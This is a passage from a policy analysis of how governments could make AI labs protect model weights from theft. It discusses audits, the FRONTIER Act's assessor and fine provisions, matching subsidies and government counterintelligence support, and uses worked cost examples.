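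One option is to publish only the scope, methods and verdict of a security audit and give the rest to a government office. But that office would hold a list of weaknesses at every lab, and according to RAND, American intelligence agencies have themselves suffered severe breaches. It is probably safer to keep the full report at the lab, where officials can read it, and occasionally send a second team to repeat part of the audit.

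### What each method can miss

In a document audit, an outside firm compares the lab's written rules with its logs and contracts and with what employees say in interviews. Auditors are good at finding rules that nobody follows, such as a deadline for closing the accounts of people who have left. They tend to miss what the lab doesn't know about, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a test server. They can confirm that a control exists more easily than they can judge whether it would stop a skilled thief. The lab usually picks and pays the auditor and knows the date of the visit.

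Penetration testers are hackers who try to break in with permission. Government testers may know from intelligence how foreign services work, which commercial testers usually don't. A successful break-in proves a weakness, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the lab is secure. If a certain kind of attack would succeed one time in five, five independent attempts would all fail about a third of the time, and the lab would look safe. Testers also work under rules and deadlines, and they don't bribe engineers or place an employee in the lab for years, as a spy agency can.

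Resident examiners, officials who work permanently at the lab, see its daily operations and can notice when staff skip approvals in the rush before a launch. But examiners who depend on the lab's staff for explanations may come to adopt the staff's view. They may also see a problem and do too little about it. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse concluded that supervisors had found serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them fast enough. Each examiner with access to sensitive systems is also another person a spy agency could recruit, so examiners should be able to inspect the systems that hold the weights without being able to copy anything.

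Incident reports cost little, and they let a regulator warn every lab about a technique that hackers used against one. But they cover only the intrusions a lab noticed and chose to disclose, so a lab with poor detection may report the fewest.

Whistleblowers are the best hope of uncovering deliberate concealment, such as a theft that managers kept quiet. But in a well-run security program few people know about a failure, so there are few potential whistleblowers and an anonymous one is easy to identify. Legal protection against retaliation therefore matters more here than in a large factory. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI law includes such protection, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

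### What RAND learned from seven other regimes

Governments and industry groups already enforce security rules in other high-risk industries. Mitch and colleagues studied seven such American regimes, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The overseers of all seven had concluded that market forces alone would not produce enough protection.

The study identifies four elements that a regime needs: someone with the authority, money and expertise to run it; security requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and penalties or lost benefits for those that don't. Where one of these was weak, compliance was less widespread and security gaps were more common. The study also recommends that requirements match a company's risk and capacity, and that regulators consult companies and be open about what they are doing.

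The nuclear power and chemical industries show how much security standards, inspections and enforcement powers depend on each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating power plant, stages mock attacks to test the guards, and can order a plant to shut down. The federal security program for high-risk chemical plants also had standards and inspectors, but Congress let its authority expire in July 2023, and the inspectors lost their power to make plants comply.

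Mitch and colleagues then compared four ways to govern AI security.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping the burden on industry low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for companies that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
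| Self-regulation, with government help | Low | Low | High |

The approaches also differ in how closely they would check labs. Under the first, officials would inspect labs in person, run their own penetration tests and protect whistleblowers. The second and third rely on incident reports, regular vulnerability scans and periodic outside audits, which work better against known weaknesses than against an attack designed for one lab.

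These ratings are informed predictions, since nobody has tried any of the four approaches on frontier labs at full strength. The "high" in the first row also assumes a capable regulator, and the authors' case studies show that this is easy to get wrong. They don't recommend a single approach, and would base the choice on how dangerous AI is likely to become and how far market incentives can be trusted. The security gap is probably widest for state spies, which would favor the first approach, the only one they expect to defend against nation-states.

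The United States is currently near the bottom of the table. In September 2026, the heads of the leading labs signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, including internal and external auditors to assess safety (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The White House has since set a December 31 deadline for labs to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). But a safety audit of how a model behaves need not cover security, including who can copy the model.

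### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (House of Representatives, 2026), would move the country toward the first row of the table. A bipartisan group introduced the bill in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and receive the reports. It would put labs into three tiers and also count the money of affiliated companies over the previous 36 months.

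| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties that bear on theft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Report a theft of weights within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan, and hire an outside auditor every year |
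| Very large frontier developer | The same, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

The middle tier has a low threshold for revenue and a high one for spending, so it would cover a lab that spends heavily but sells little, which California's $500 million revenue threshold would miss.

Under the bill, a large developer's plan would have to explain its "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The bill doesn't specify a security level or a class of attacker. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the plans and would review them every year. Those requirements could make something like RAND's SL3 legally binding. If they are vague, the bill would differ little from the state laws that let each lab write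 its own plan.

The yearly audit covers only whether the lab has substantially complied with its own plan. The lab chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. Because a detailed report is dangerous, the bill sensibly lets the lab make auditors work on its premises and stop them from taking notes or removing material. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, explain what kind of information it removed and why, and send the Under Secretary the full version. Sending the full version creates a central store of weaknesses that a spy would want, though the lab hands over few documents.

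At the largest labs, licensed assessors would judge whether the plan is good enough. The assessor sends each report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, and must describe any limits the lab placed on its access. The lab has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations, and the assessor then has a week to say whether that is adequate. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a theft.

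Assessors can lose their license if a model they approved turns out to be inadequately protected and they had not pointed out the problem. This would give them a reason to be honest, which they need because the bill makes them immune from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe.

The bill's standard is weak for theft, however, because protection is acceptable under it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the imaginary lab's model brings society $5 billion of benefits a year. If the lab spends $139 million on security, the expected external loss from theft is $900 million, so the model passes even though the lab spends far too little. Judge Hand's test, which compares the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents, would be a better standard.

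The bill fines a very large developer that fails to hire an assessor, denies the assessor access, doesn't answer a report or gives misleading answers. It doesn't clearly fine a developer that truthfully answers a report of inadequate security but does too little to fix it, unless that failure also violates the developer's own plan or the Under Secretary's minimum.

A lab has 72 hours to report a theft, starting when it learns enough to reasonably believe the theft happened, so the clock never starts if the lab never looks for thefts. Members of the public, who would include employees, can also report incidents in confidence, but the Under Secretary doesn't have to review their reports, only those from labs. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions no protection for whistleblowers.

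Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new one. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days, and a lab that defied such an order could owe up to $10 million a day. The emergency power covers developing, deploying and using a model, but storing one isn't listed, so the power might not apply to an old model that sits unused on a badly guarded server.

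By December 2026 the bill had not become law. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Representative Lori Trahan outlined a revised version on November 19, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised version would let stronger state laws stand, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with Trahan, has not formally joined it. Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP expects them to struggle, partly because Trump has resisted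 anything that might slow the industry.

### Examiners who stay

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned plan that became public in November, would go further than the FRONTIER Act on access. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. They would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. The plan borrows the idea from the oversight of big banks and nuclear plants, and cites the Pentagon's practice of keeping staff inside weapons factories. Examiners would deal only with national security, not business decisions or content moderation.

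The plan would also fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act. Within six months, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several security and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories.

A lab can't replace a federal examiner it dislikes, as it could a private assessor. An examiner stationed at the lab can also see the daily habits that protect the weights, which an assessor who reports twice a year would rarely see. But private firms can pay more for skilled people and hire them faster, which may matter more in the first years. A sensible compromise would be to have licensed firms do most of the testing and keep a few federal examiners on site to watch how the lab handles the weights.

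The plan is weakest on what happens after an examiner finds a problem. It proposes liability and penalties for companies that conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warnings, but it does so under the heading of AI for defense and names no amounts. It states no penalty that an examiner could invoke after finding badly guarded weights in a commercial product. It also doesn't say how many examiners the government would need or who would pay them.

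Lawmakers are considering similar ideas. Hashim and colleagues describe two proposals. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside labs to test models before anyone uses them. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license to release an advanced model. A report commissioned by California's governor has also called for independent monitors in labs.

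### How large must a fine be?

The imaginary lab would save about $140 million a year by ignoring a rule requiring it to spend $369 million, far more than a single $1 million fine. But under the FRONTIER Act, it could owe $365 million for one violation that continued for a year. The lab would comply if the chance of being caught and fined in full exceeded 38 percent (140 ÷ 365). If courts usually imposed half the maximum, the chance would have to be 77 percent.

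Adding a second method of checking can lead a lab to comply when one method would not. Suppose an audit has a 30 percent chance of exposing the lab's shortfall. The expected fine is then $110 million, and the lab ignores the law. If government penetration testers independently have a 30 percent chance too, the chance that at least one method exposes the shortfall is 51 percent, the expected fine is $186 million, and the lab complies. If both methods miss the same things, the second adds little.

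A regulator with weak inspections can also set a lower spending requirement. The table shows the highest requirement the lab would obey, for different chances of paying the full $365 million.

| Yearly chance of the full fine | Highest requirement the lab would obey | Chance of theft | Total yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $139m | 5% | $1,139m |
| 10% | $238m | 1.8% | $608m |
| 20% | $290m | 1.1% | $511m |
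| 30% | $334m | 0.7% | $476m |
| 38% | $369m | 0.5% | $469m |

If a lab faces a 20 percent chance of the full fine, a rule requiring it to spend $369 million on security leads it to spend only $139 million, because it prefers to risk the fine. If the rule requires $290 million, the lab complies, which saves society most of the avoidable cost. The example assumes that a lab owes the same fine however far it falls short. If the fine grew with the shortfall, an ambitious rule would fail less badly, since the lab would have a reason to comply partially.

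This assumes that the requirement is fixed. If a lab writes its own plan and pays fines for breaking it, its lawyers will advise it to promise little, so the lab's obligations would have to come mostly from the Under Secretary's minimum.

Fines for hiding a theft would have to be far larger. In the earlier example, the lab's expected damages after a theft were $1.2 billion under present law, partly because only half the victims could trace the harm to its model. If the lab reported the theft, all of them could, and its expected damages would double to $2.4 billion. If it stayed silent and the truth came out after a year, it would owe the $2.4 billion plus a fine of up to $365 million. Silence would still be cheaper unless the chance of discovery were above about three in four. The example leaves out the harm that an early warning would prevent, which might lower the damages, and the possibility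 that executives go to prison for a cover-up. But if the chance of discovery were one in four, the fine would have to reach $3.6 billion, or about $10 million a day for a year, to make reporting worthwhile. The July bill allows fines of that size only for labs that defy an emergency order.

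## Should taxpayers share the cost of lab security?

Taxpayers have a good reason to pay for security research that every lab can use, and a weaker one to pay part of each lab's security bill. In the worked example, a subsidy large enough to close the gap would cost the government $332 million a year for $230 million of extra security, because it would also pay for protection the lab would have bought anyway. But a subsidy can work without anyone tracing a theft or proving a lab at fault, and labs would have little reason to resist it.

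### The rate that closes the gap

Under a matching subsidy, the government pays a fixed share *m* of every dollar the lab spends on security. The lab's yearly cost in millions of dollars is then

(1 − m) × s + 400 × e^(−s/100)

The cost to society is still s + 4,000 × e^(−s/100), since a dollar of security uses up a dollar's worth of work and equipment whoever pays for it. If *m* is 90 percent, the lab's cost becomes

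0.1 × s + 400 × e^(−s/100) = 0.1 × [s + 4,000 × e^(−s/100)]

This is exactly a tenth of society's cost, so the lab spends $369 million, the amount that minimizes both its own cost and society's.

The right matching rate is the external loss divided by the total loss, here $18 billion out of $20 billion, or 90 percent. This holds however spending affects risk, even if protection improves in steps. In the earlier case, spending beyond $139 million achieves nothing until the lab completes a $500 million program. With a 90 percent match, and counting the lab's own expected loss from theft, completing the program costs the lab $60 million a year, compared with $114 million if it stops at $139 million. The lab therefore completes the program, and the government doesn't need to know where the step is.

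### Paying for what the lab would have bought anyway

At the 90 percent rate, the government pays $332 million of the $369 million and the lab pays $37 million. Without the subsidy, the lab would have spent $139 million, so $102 million of the public money replaces the lab's own spending, an effect economists call crowding out.

| Share the government pays | Total security spending | Government's cost | Chance of theft | Total yearly cost to society |
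|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $139m | $0 | 5% | $1,139m |
| 50% | $208m | $104m | 2.5% | $708m |
| 75% | $277m | $208m | 1.25% | $527m |
| 90% | $369m | $332m | 0.5% | $469m |

At each of these rates, the government pays about $1.50 for every extra dollar of security. A 50 percent match provides the same protection as strict liability did when victims won one case in four and the lab could pay at most $8 billion.

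Taxes also do harm because people work or invest less to avoid them. If each tax dollar did 30 cents of such harm, the best rate would fall to about 86 percent and the total yearly cost to society would be $562 million, still about half the cost of doing nothing.

The government could save money by matching only what the lab spends above $139 million. The lab would still spend $369 million, and the public cost would fall to $207 million. But the government would have to know what the lab would have spent without help, and the lab has an incentive to understate it. When Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981, it used each company's average research spending over the previous three years as the baseline. Spending more in one year therefore reduced a company's credit in later years, and Congress changed the formula in 1989.

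The share of the money that is wasted depends on who bears the loss from a theft. If the lab would lose $20 billion and everyone else $2 billion, the right rate would be only 9 percent. The government would pay $34 million a year and get less than $10 million of extra security.

Theft by a foreign intelligence service creates the opposite problem. If a theft would cost the lab $100 million and everyone else $20 billion, the right match rate is 99.5 percent, and a 90 percent match would lead the lab to spend only $69 million on protecting against it. When the government has to pay for nearly all of the security, it should probably choose what to buy.

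### Grants, tax credits and contracts

A matching grant lets an agency decide which projects to support, so the agency can favor defenses against spies, which the lab has the least reason to choose on its own. But the agency needs staff who can judge those projects, and Congress may change the budget every year, while a secure building takes several years to finish.

A tax credit is quicker because it requires no approval of individual projects, but the lab alone decides what to buy. An ordinary credit is also worth nothing to a company that owes no tax, and a lab that is losing money may owe none for years. The closest proposal to a matching subsidy is a credit in H.R. 8516, a House bill, which would cover half the cost of cybersecurity training for employees, according to PolicyRisk's *HR8516* and the American Action Forum. The credit is open to businesses generally and would not help secure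 the machines that hold a lab's weights.

Some government contracts reimburse a supplier's costs, including part of its overhead, and defense companies recover security spending this way. The government normally pays a share of overhead that matches its share of the company's business. If 5 percent of the imaginary lab's sales were under such contracts, the matching rate would be about 5 percent and the lab would spend only $5 million more. The government could also pay the full cost of a separate protected system for its own classified work. That would secure the copy of the weights on that system, but a thief could still try to steal the lab's other copies.

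### Hardware that does not exist yet

Labs cannot buy some of the protection they need. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes AI chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor that could check how someone uses them. A company that developed these chips would risk labs refusing to pay more for them.

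The government could reduce that risk with a prize for the first company whose design passes a stated test. Alternatively, it could promise to buy a certain number of devices at a set price if they work. Donors made a similar promise in 2009, when they pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Either way, taxpayers pay nothing if every design fails, and they are unlikely to pay for something that would have happened anyway. With a purchase commitment, the hardware also gets used, at least in the government's own data centers.

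The test is difficult to write because a chip can resist every listed attack and still fail against one that nobody thought of. The sums on offer have also been small. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered between $2 million and $10 million for designs and prototypes, and protecting weights was one of several aims. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends prizes for technology that verifies how AI systems are used, but proposes funding them with philanthropic money.

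### Research that every lab can use

A lab that pays for security research gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals and the public gain too. Suppose there are five labs like the imaginary one, and research costing $500 million a year would make each dollar of security spending twice as effective. Society would save about $2.7 billion a year. Each lab would save $85 million a year, or $423 million for all five, so they wouldn't fund the research even if they pooled their money. Public money for this research would therefore replace almost no private money.

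The labs would still respond by cutting their security budgets, from $139 million to $104 million each. But the chance of theft would halve to 2.5 percent, and the security gap would shrink from $230 million to $115 million because protection had become cheaper.

Nevo proposes research of this kind. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to replace insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs do what they should. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would also fund secure hardware and develop it until companies could adopt it. Other programs would help chip makers use the government's anti-tampering technology, some of which it has not yet shared. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon 2025) also calls for research on securing AI hardware and infrastructure.

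Research funding has limits as a subsidy. Labs already do some security research, which public programs could displace. Publishing a defense also helps attackers look for its weaknesses, and the defense protects only the labs that install it. Nevo's proposed pilot sites would partly address adoption, and they could also house, in an emergency, a model found to be dangerous only after training.

### What a market model adds

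A subsidy can also go to the wrong company, as Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows with a model of ordinary AI accidents. One provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency pays through its reputation or a penalty, and the provider pays nothing. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety training, and the firms then bargain over fees. Each firm next decides how much training to add, and finally how much to sell. A firm's cost per unit of sales is

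a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where *k* is the firm's own safety training and *n* is the provider's. The exponent *ρ* is below 1 because general training suits a firm's particular task less well. The constant *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets how much poor training adds, and *β* is how fast training helps.

In this model, each firm has a target for total safety and buys only what the provider hasn't supplied. If the target is ten units and the provider supplies four, the firm adds six. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to seven, the firm cuts its own to three and the total stays at ten. Paying the provider therefore improves safety only once the firms have stopped investing, and until then a subsidy has to go to the firms to raise the total.

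Tsoy also finds that the provider may invest less than would be best for the whole industry, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. A subsidy could correct this. Audits that enforce a minimum level never reduce total safety, and fines for accidents increase it, but both lower profits. A very strict minimum could also drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, at the public's expense.

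The results apply only partly to theft. Tsoy's formula for accidents has the same form as the one the economists Gordon and Loeb used for security breaches in 2002, so diminishing returns work in a similar way. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, and the market incentive he describes is probably much weaker for theft. A travel agency will pay more for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay to protect strangers from a spy who steals the AI model.

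Travel agencies can't guard the weights either, so the lab is usually the right company to subsidize. But many labs keep their weights in cloud companies' data centers. If the government paid a lab for protection its cloud company would otherwise have supplied, the cloud company could cut back its own protection, as Tsoy's firms do.

### What Congress has proposed to spend

The bills of 2026 would pay mainly for standards, testing and research. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for an AI security center at NIST, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9363*, though Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes a draft with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, the government's existing center for AI standards and testing. That money would have to cover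 all of CAISI's work, including monitoring foreign competitors and licensing auditors.

Other bills come closer to addressing weight security but seem to offer labs no money for it. Bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have an AI standards center help improve defenses against model tampering and extraction (copying a model's abilities). Cybersecurity Dive describes a House bill under which NIST and the Energy Department would set up AI security testbeds with federal laboratories and companies. Congress's audit office would also examine how well developers protect their weights.

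A 90 percent match for the five hypothetical labs would cost $1.66 billion a year, or 83 times the yearly sum in H.R. 9363. Even the $100 million would cover less than a third of one lab's match. At these levels, Congress could realistically fund shared research but not labs' security bills.

### Relabeling, incumbents and extra models

Many expenses, such as new servers or background checks, serve both security and ordinary business. If the government pays 90 percent of security costs, a lab that passes off $100 million of ordinary costs as security collects $90 million without improving its security. The lab also has little reason to bargain with suppliers, because overpaying one by $1 million costs it only $100,000. The government could pay only for things used solely for security, such as outside break-in tests and isolated storage for weights. But it would then need a list of approved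 measures, which can go out of date like the list in a mandate.

Matching money also favors large companies, since those that spend the most receive the most, and experienced applicants are better at winning grants. But it can still help small labs. With a 90 percent match open to every lab on the same terms, a lab with $500 million of revenue would pay about 7 percent of it for security, instead of 74 percent under a mandate.

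A subsidy can also lead labs to train models that aren't worth their risk. Suppose the imaginary lab considers another model of the same kind, which would earn $200 million a year before the costs of security and theft and bring no other benefit to society. Without a subsidy, those costs are $239 million for the lab, so it doesn't train the model. With a 90 percent match, they fall to $47 million and the lab trains it, even though the cost to society is $469 million. Strict liability and a mandate don't have this effect, because they make a dangerous model more expensive to own.

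### Is it fair to pay rich companies?

The most natural objection to a subsidy is that the labs are rich and own the weights. Factory owners usually have to pay for their own pollution filters. The match would make the imaginary lab's owners $192 million a year better off, and the taxpayers funding it would include people whom a theft would hurt.

Supporters can reply that the public would be buying its own protection. In the example, taxpayers spend $332 million and outsiders' expected losses fall by $810 million. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher 2026) also argues that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". But the government can take responsibility for security without paying for it. A mandate that labs obeyed would give outsiders the same protection, and a lab with tens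 of billions of dollars in cash could afford to comply.

The government could also recover the money through taxes. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the companies involved could finance part of a subsidy. A levy of $332 million a year on each frontier model would recover the whole match and stop the lab from training the extra model. But the lab would then pay as much as under a mandate, so there would be little reason to call the policy a subsidy.

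The public could also own part of the labs. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposed that every leading American developer give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation, enough to match the five imaginary labs' spending for about 25 years. The talks were at an early stage and had no connection to paying for security.

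The objection to taxpayers sharing the cost is strongest for ordinary protection against criminals and competitors, which a lab needs for its own business, and weakest for defenses against foreign intelligence services, because the lab may gain almost nothing from those defenses.

### Information, enforcement and distortion

To set a matching rate, the government needs to know only what share of the loss falls outside the lab, not how spending lowers the risk. But a wrong estimate of that share can make the subsidy useless. If open-weight models cut the external loss to $3 billion, the right rate would be 60 percent. A 90 percent match would then cost society slightly more than doing nothing, as would a $369 million mandate.

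A subsidy is easier to enforce than a mandate because a lab must share its financial records to get the money. Auditors can check invoices and reclaim payments without waiting for a theft. But an invoice shows only that the lab bought something, and a badly configured storage system costs as much as a good one. The government could withhold part of each payment until outside testers have tried to break in.

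Public research distorts labs' behavior least, because labs receive no payment that depends on what they classify as security. It requires the government to know which problems are worth solving, and its intelligence agencies have some of that knowledge.

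## What can government counterintelligence add to a lab's own defenses?

Counterintelligence means finding and stopping foreign spies. A government can learn from its own spies which labs a foreign service is targeting, check employees against secret records, tap a suspect's phone, and punish the country behind a theft. This help is most valuable against state spies, whom labs have the least reason and ability to stop. But some of it would lead labs to spend less on their own security, and in the worked example one form of help would leave the chance of theft unchanged.

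The labs say they need the government's help. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence among the capabilities no private company can replicate. Most leading labs are American, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British agencies matter too.

| Service | Main suppliers in the US | Main suppliers in the UK | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
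| Warnings about foreign services | NSA, FBI, CISA | MI5, National Cyber Security Centre | Fear of exposing sources, few lab employees with clearances |
| Test attacks | NSA, CISA, military teams | Private testers approved by the National Cyber Security Centre | Too few testers, labs' distrust |
| Background checks | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | UK Security Vetting | Foreign staff, delays, limited legal authority |
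| Investigation and prosecution | FBI, Justice Department | MI5, police, prosecutors | Late discovery, thieves who live abroad |
| Retaliation | Treasury, Commerce and State Departments | Foreign Office | Trade and diplomatic interests |

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps defend American military networks. CISA is the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. MI5 is Britain's domestic security service, and the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

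### Warnings

The government can warn a lab that a foreign service wants its models, describe how that service's hackers usually get in, or list the internet addresses they are using this week. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too many such addresses, which companies can often find for themselves, and too little information that would help executives decide how much to invest. Other interviewees said that the information was sometimes irrelevant and that too many agencies were involved.

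The main obstacle is secrecy. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that agencies can already share threat intelligence with AI companies, but that some of it could reveal classified sources or methods. Suppose an American spy inside a foreign service learns which server its hackers will use against a lab. If the lab blocks that server before the attack, the foreign service may start looking for the spy.

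The government can share intelligence with a lab by clearing some of its employees or by writing a "tearline", a declassified version that leaves out where the information came from. A cleared employee can learn more, but has to read the intelligence in a secure room and can't pass it on to the uncleared engineers who run the lab's network. A tearline can reach everyone who needs it, but may be too vague to act on. Google already handles classified information, while newer labs may not have the facilities.

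Agencies can also warn only about threats they look for. Mitch and colleagues suggest ranking threats to AI labs among the priorities that guide American intelligence collection. *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, focuses instead on having intelligence agencies track rivals' computing power, models and technical talent. That might reveal a theft afterward, for example if a foreign lab suddenly improved, but it is less likely to reveal a plan to steal a model.

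Secret channels can work when both sides have a reason to use them. In December 2026 AI companies told the NSA about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption, according to an AP report published by WPXI, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The agency then issued a public warning, and Cloudflare's chief executive said his company had received a briefing whose details he couldn't disclose. A lab would probably be less willing to report a theft, because the news would embarrass it.

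### Test attacks

Government testers can spend longer on a target than most commercial testers. Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests usually last two to three months, whereas CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, imitating a skilled state attacker. Some military testers also use classified reports to copy the methods of particular countries.

However, there are too few of these testers. The Defense Department already needs them and struggles to keep them, and CISA lost some of its own in the government cuts of early 2025. Defense suppliers can get such tests for free, and offering the same to labs would be a small in-kind subsidy.

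Labs may also refuse government testing because they worry about their trade secrets, their duty to protect customers' data, and the regulation that bad results might bring. Google has particular reason for caution, since documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA and GCHQ had tapped the links between its data centers. The NSA also sometimes keeps software flaws secret so that it can use them against foreign targets, which gives it a reason not to tell a lab about every weakness it knows. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with tests in which the lab's own security team watches and learns as the government's testers work.

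### Background checks

A lab can call an applicant's former employers, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's links to a foreign spy agency. Mitch and colleagues describe several ways the government could help.

A government could give security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs even if they don't work on government contracts. Officials would then keep checking criminal, financial and terrorism records for new problems. But American clearances require citizenship, which excludes many researchers that labs depend on, and the agency that investigates applicants already has a large backlog. British vetting doesn't generally require citizenship, though applicants usually need several years of residence.

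The government could instead investigate employees without issuing clearances and let the lab decide what to do with the findings. These investigations could cover foreign staff but would need new legal authority. In the simplest option, labs would submit names and the government would return a pass or fail. A similar program for chemical plants, which has since lapsed, found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who were seeking access.

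Finding a spy among thousands of employees is harder than those ten cases might suggest. Suppose 2,000 people at a lab can reach sensitive systems and two of them are spies. If the check flags 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag about 22 people, about 20 of them innocent. The check is useful for deciding whom to look at more closely, but a lab that dismissed everyone it flagged would mostly dismiss innocent people.

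Checks also miss people who become spies after they are hired. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were American citizens with high clearances, and both sold secrets to Moscow for years.

### Investigation and retaliation

Police and intelligence agencies can get warrants to intercept calls, search homes and obtain bank records. A lab can monitor its own computers, but it has none of these powers. They are useful mainly after someone has noticed a problem. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI computing systems. According to the indictment, he copied files for about a year and stopped months before Google discovered it. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

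Former FBI director Christopher Wray said the bureau was opening a new China-related counterintelligence case "every 12 hours", according to War on the Rocks (2025). That is about 730 a year across every industry, so labs compete with defense companies and universities for the same investigators. In Britain, the National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to obtain trade secrets for a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years.

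If a foreign hacker stays in his own country, a prosecution does little more than name him. Governments can also impose sanctions on companies that use stolen technology, restrict their access to advanced chips, or expel diplomats. It is uncertain whether these measures deter theft. In 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun the year before, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. A frontier model would also be worth far more to a rival state than most trade secrets, so even if the threat of sanctions reduced hacking then, it might not deter the theft of model weights.

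### What Washington ordered in 2026

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promises to protect American intellectual property from theft, but does little about theft from labs. Most of its duties concern the security of government systems. It also creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and a voluntary program for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, which could include someone who used it to break into a lab.

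Model testing could help indirectly, because knowing what a model can do helps a government judge how much harm its theft would cause. But testing also gives government staff access to unreleased models, and spies could exploit that access. The NSA has a leading part in the testing program, and its deputy director wants access to "all" models, DiMolfetta reported in August (*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

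The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days after the order, deals with labs more directly. It instructs the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with willing companies by early October. The help could include threat intelligence, joint test attacks, assistance with vetting staff, protection for data centers, and security research that companies couldn't undertake alone. These are close to the options RAND described in 2025, but the memorandum sets no budget for them and doesn't require agencies to publish results.

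It also divides the job among several agencies. Mitch and colleagues wanted a single agency to deal with labs and thought CISA or the NSA might suit intelligence work better than CAISI, the government's AI testing center. Rosen and Covino propose that the NSA offer threat detection to labs and to the data centers that hold weights, and that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence collect and distribute warnings. For a lab, having one contact who can pass on information from every agency probably matters more than which agency employs that person. Rosen and Covino also propose that Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI share information and test models together. The institute evaluates models and doesn't investigate spies, so MI5 would still have to catch them.

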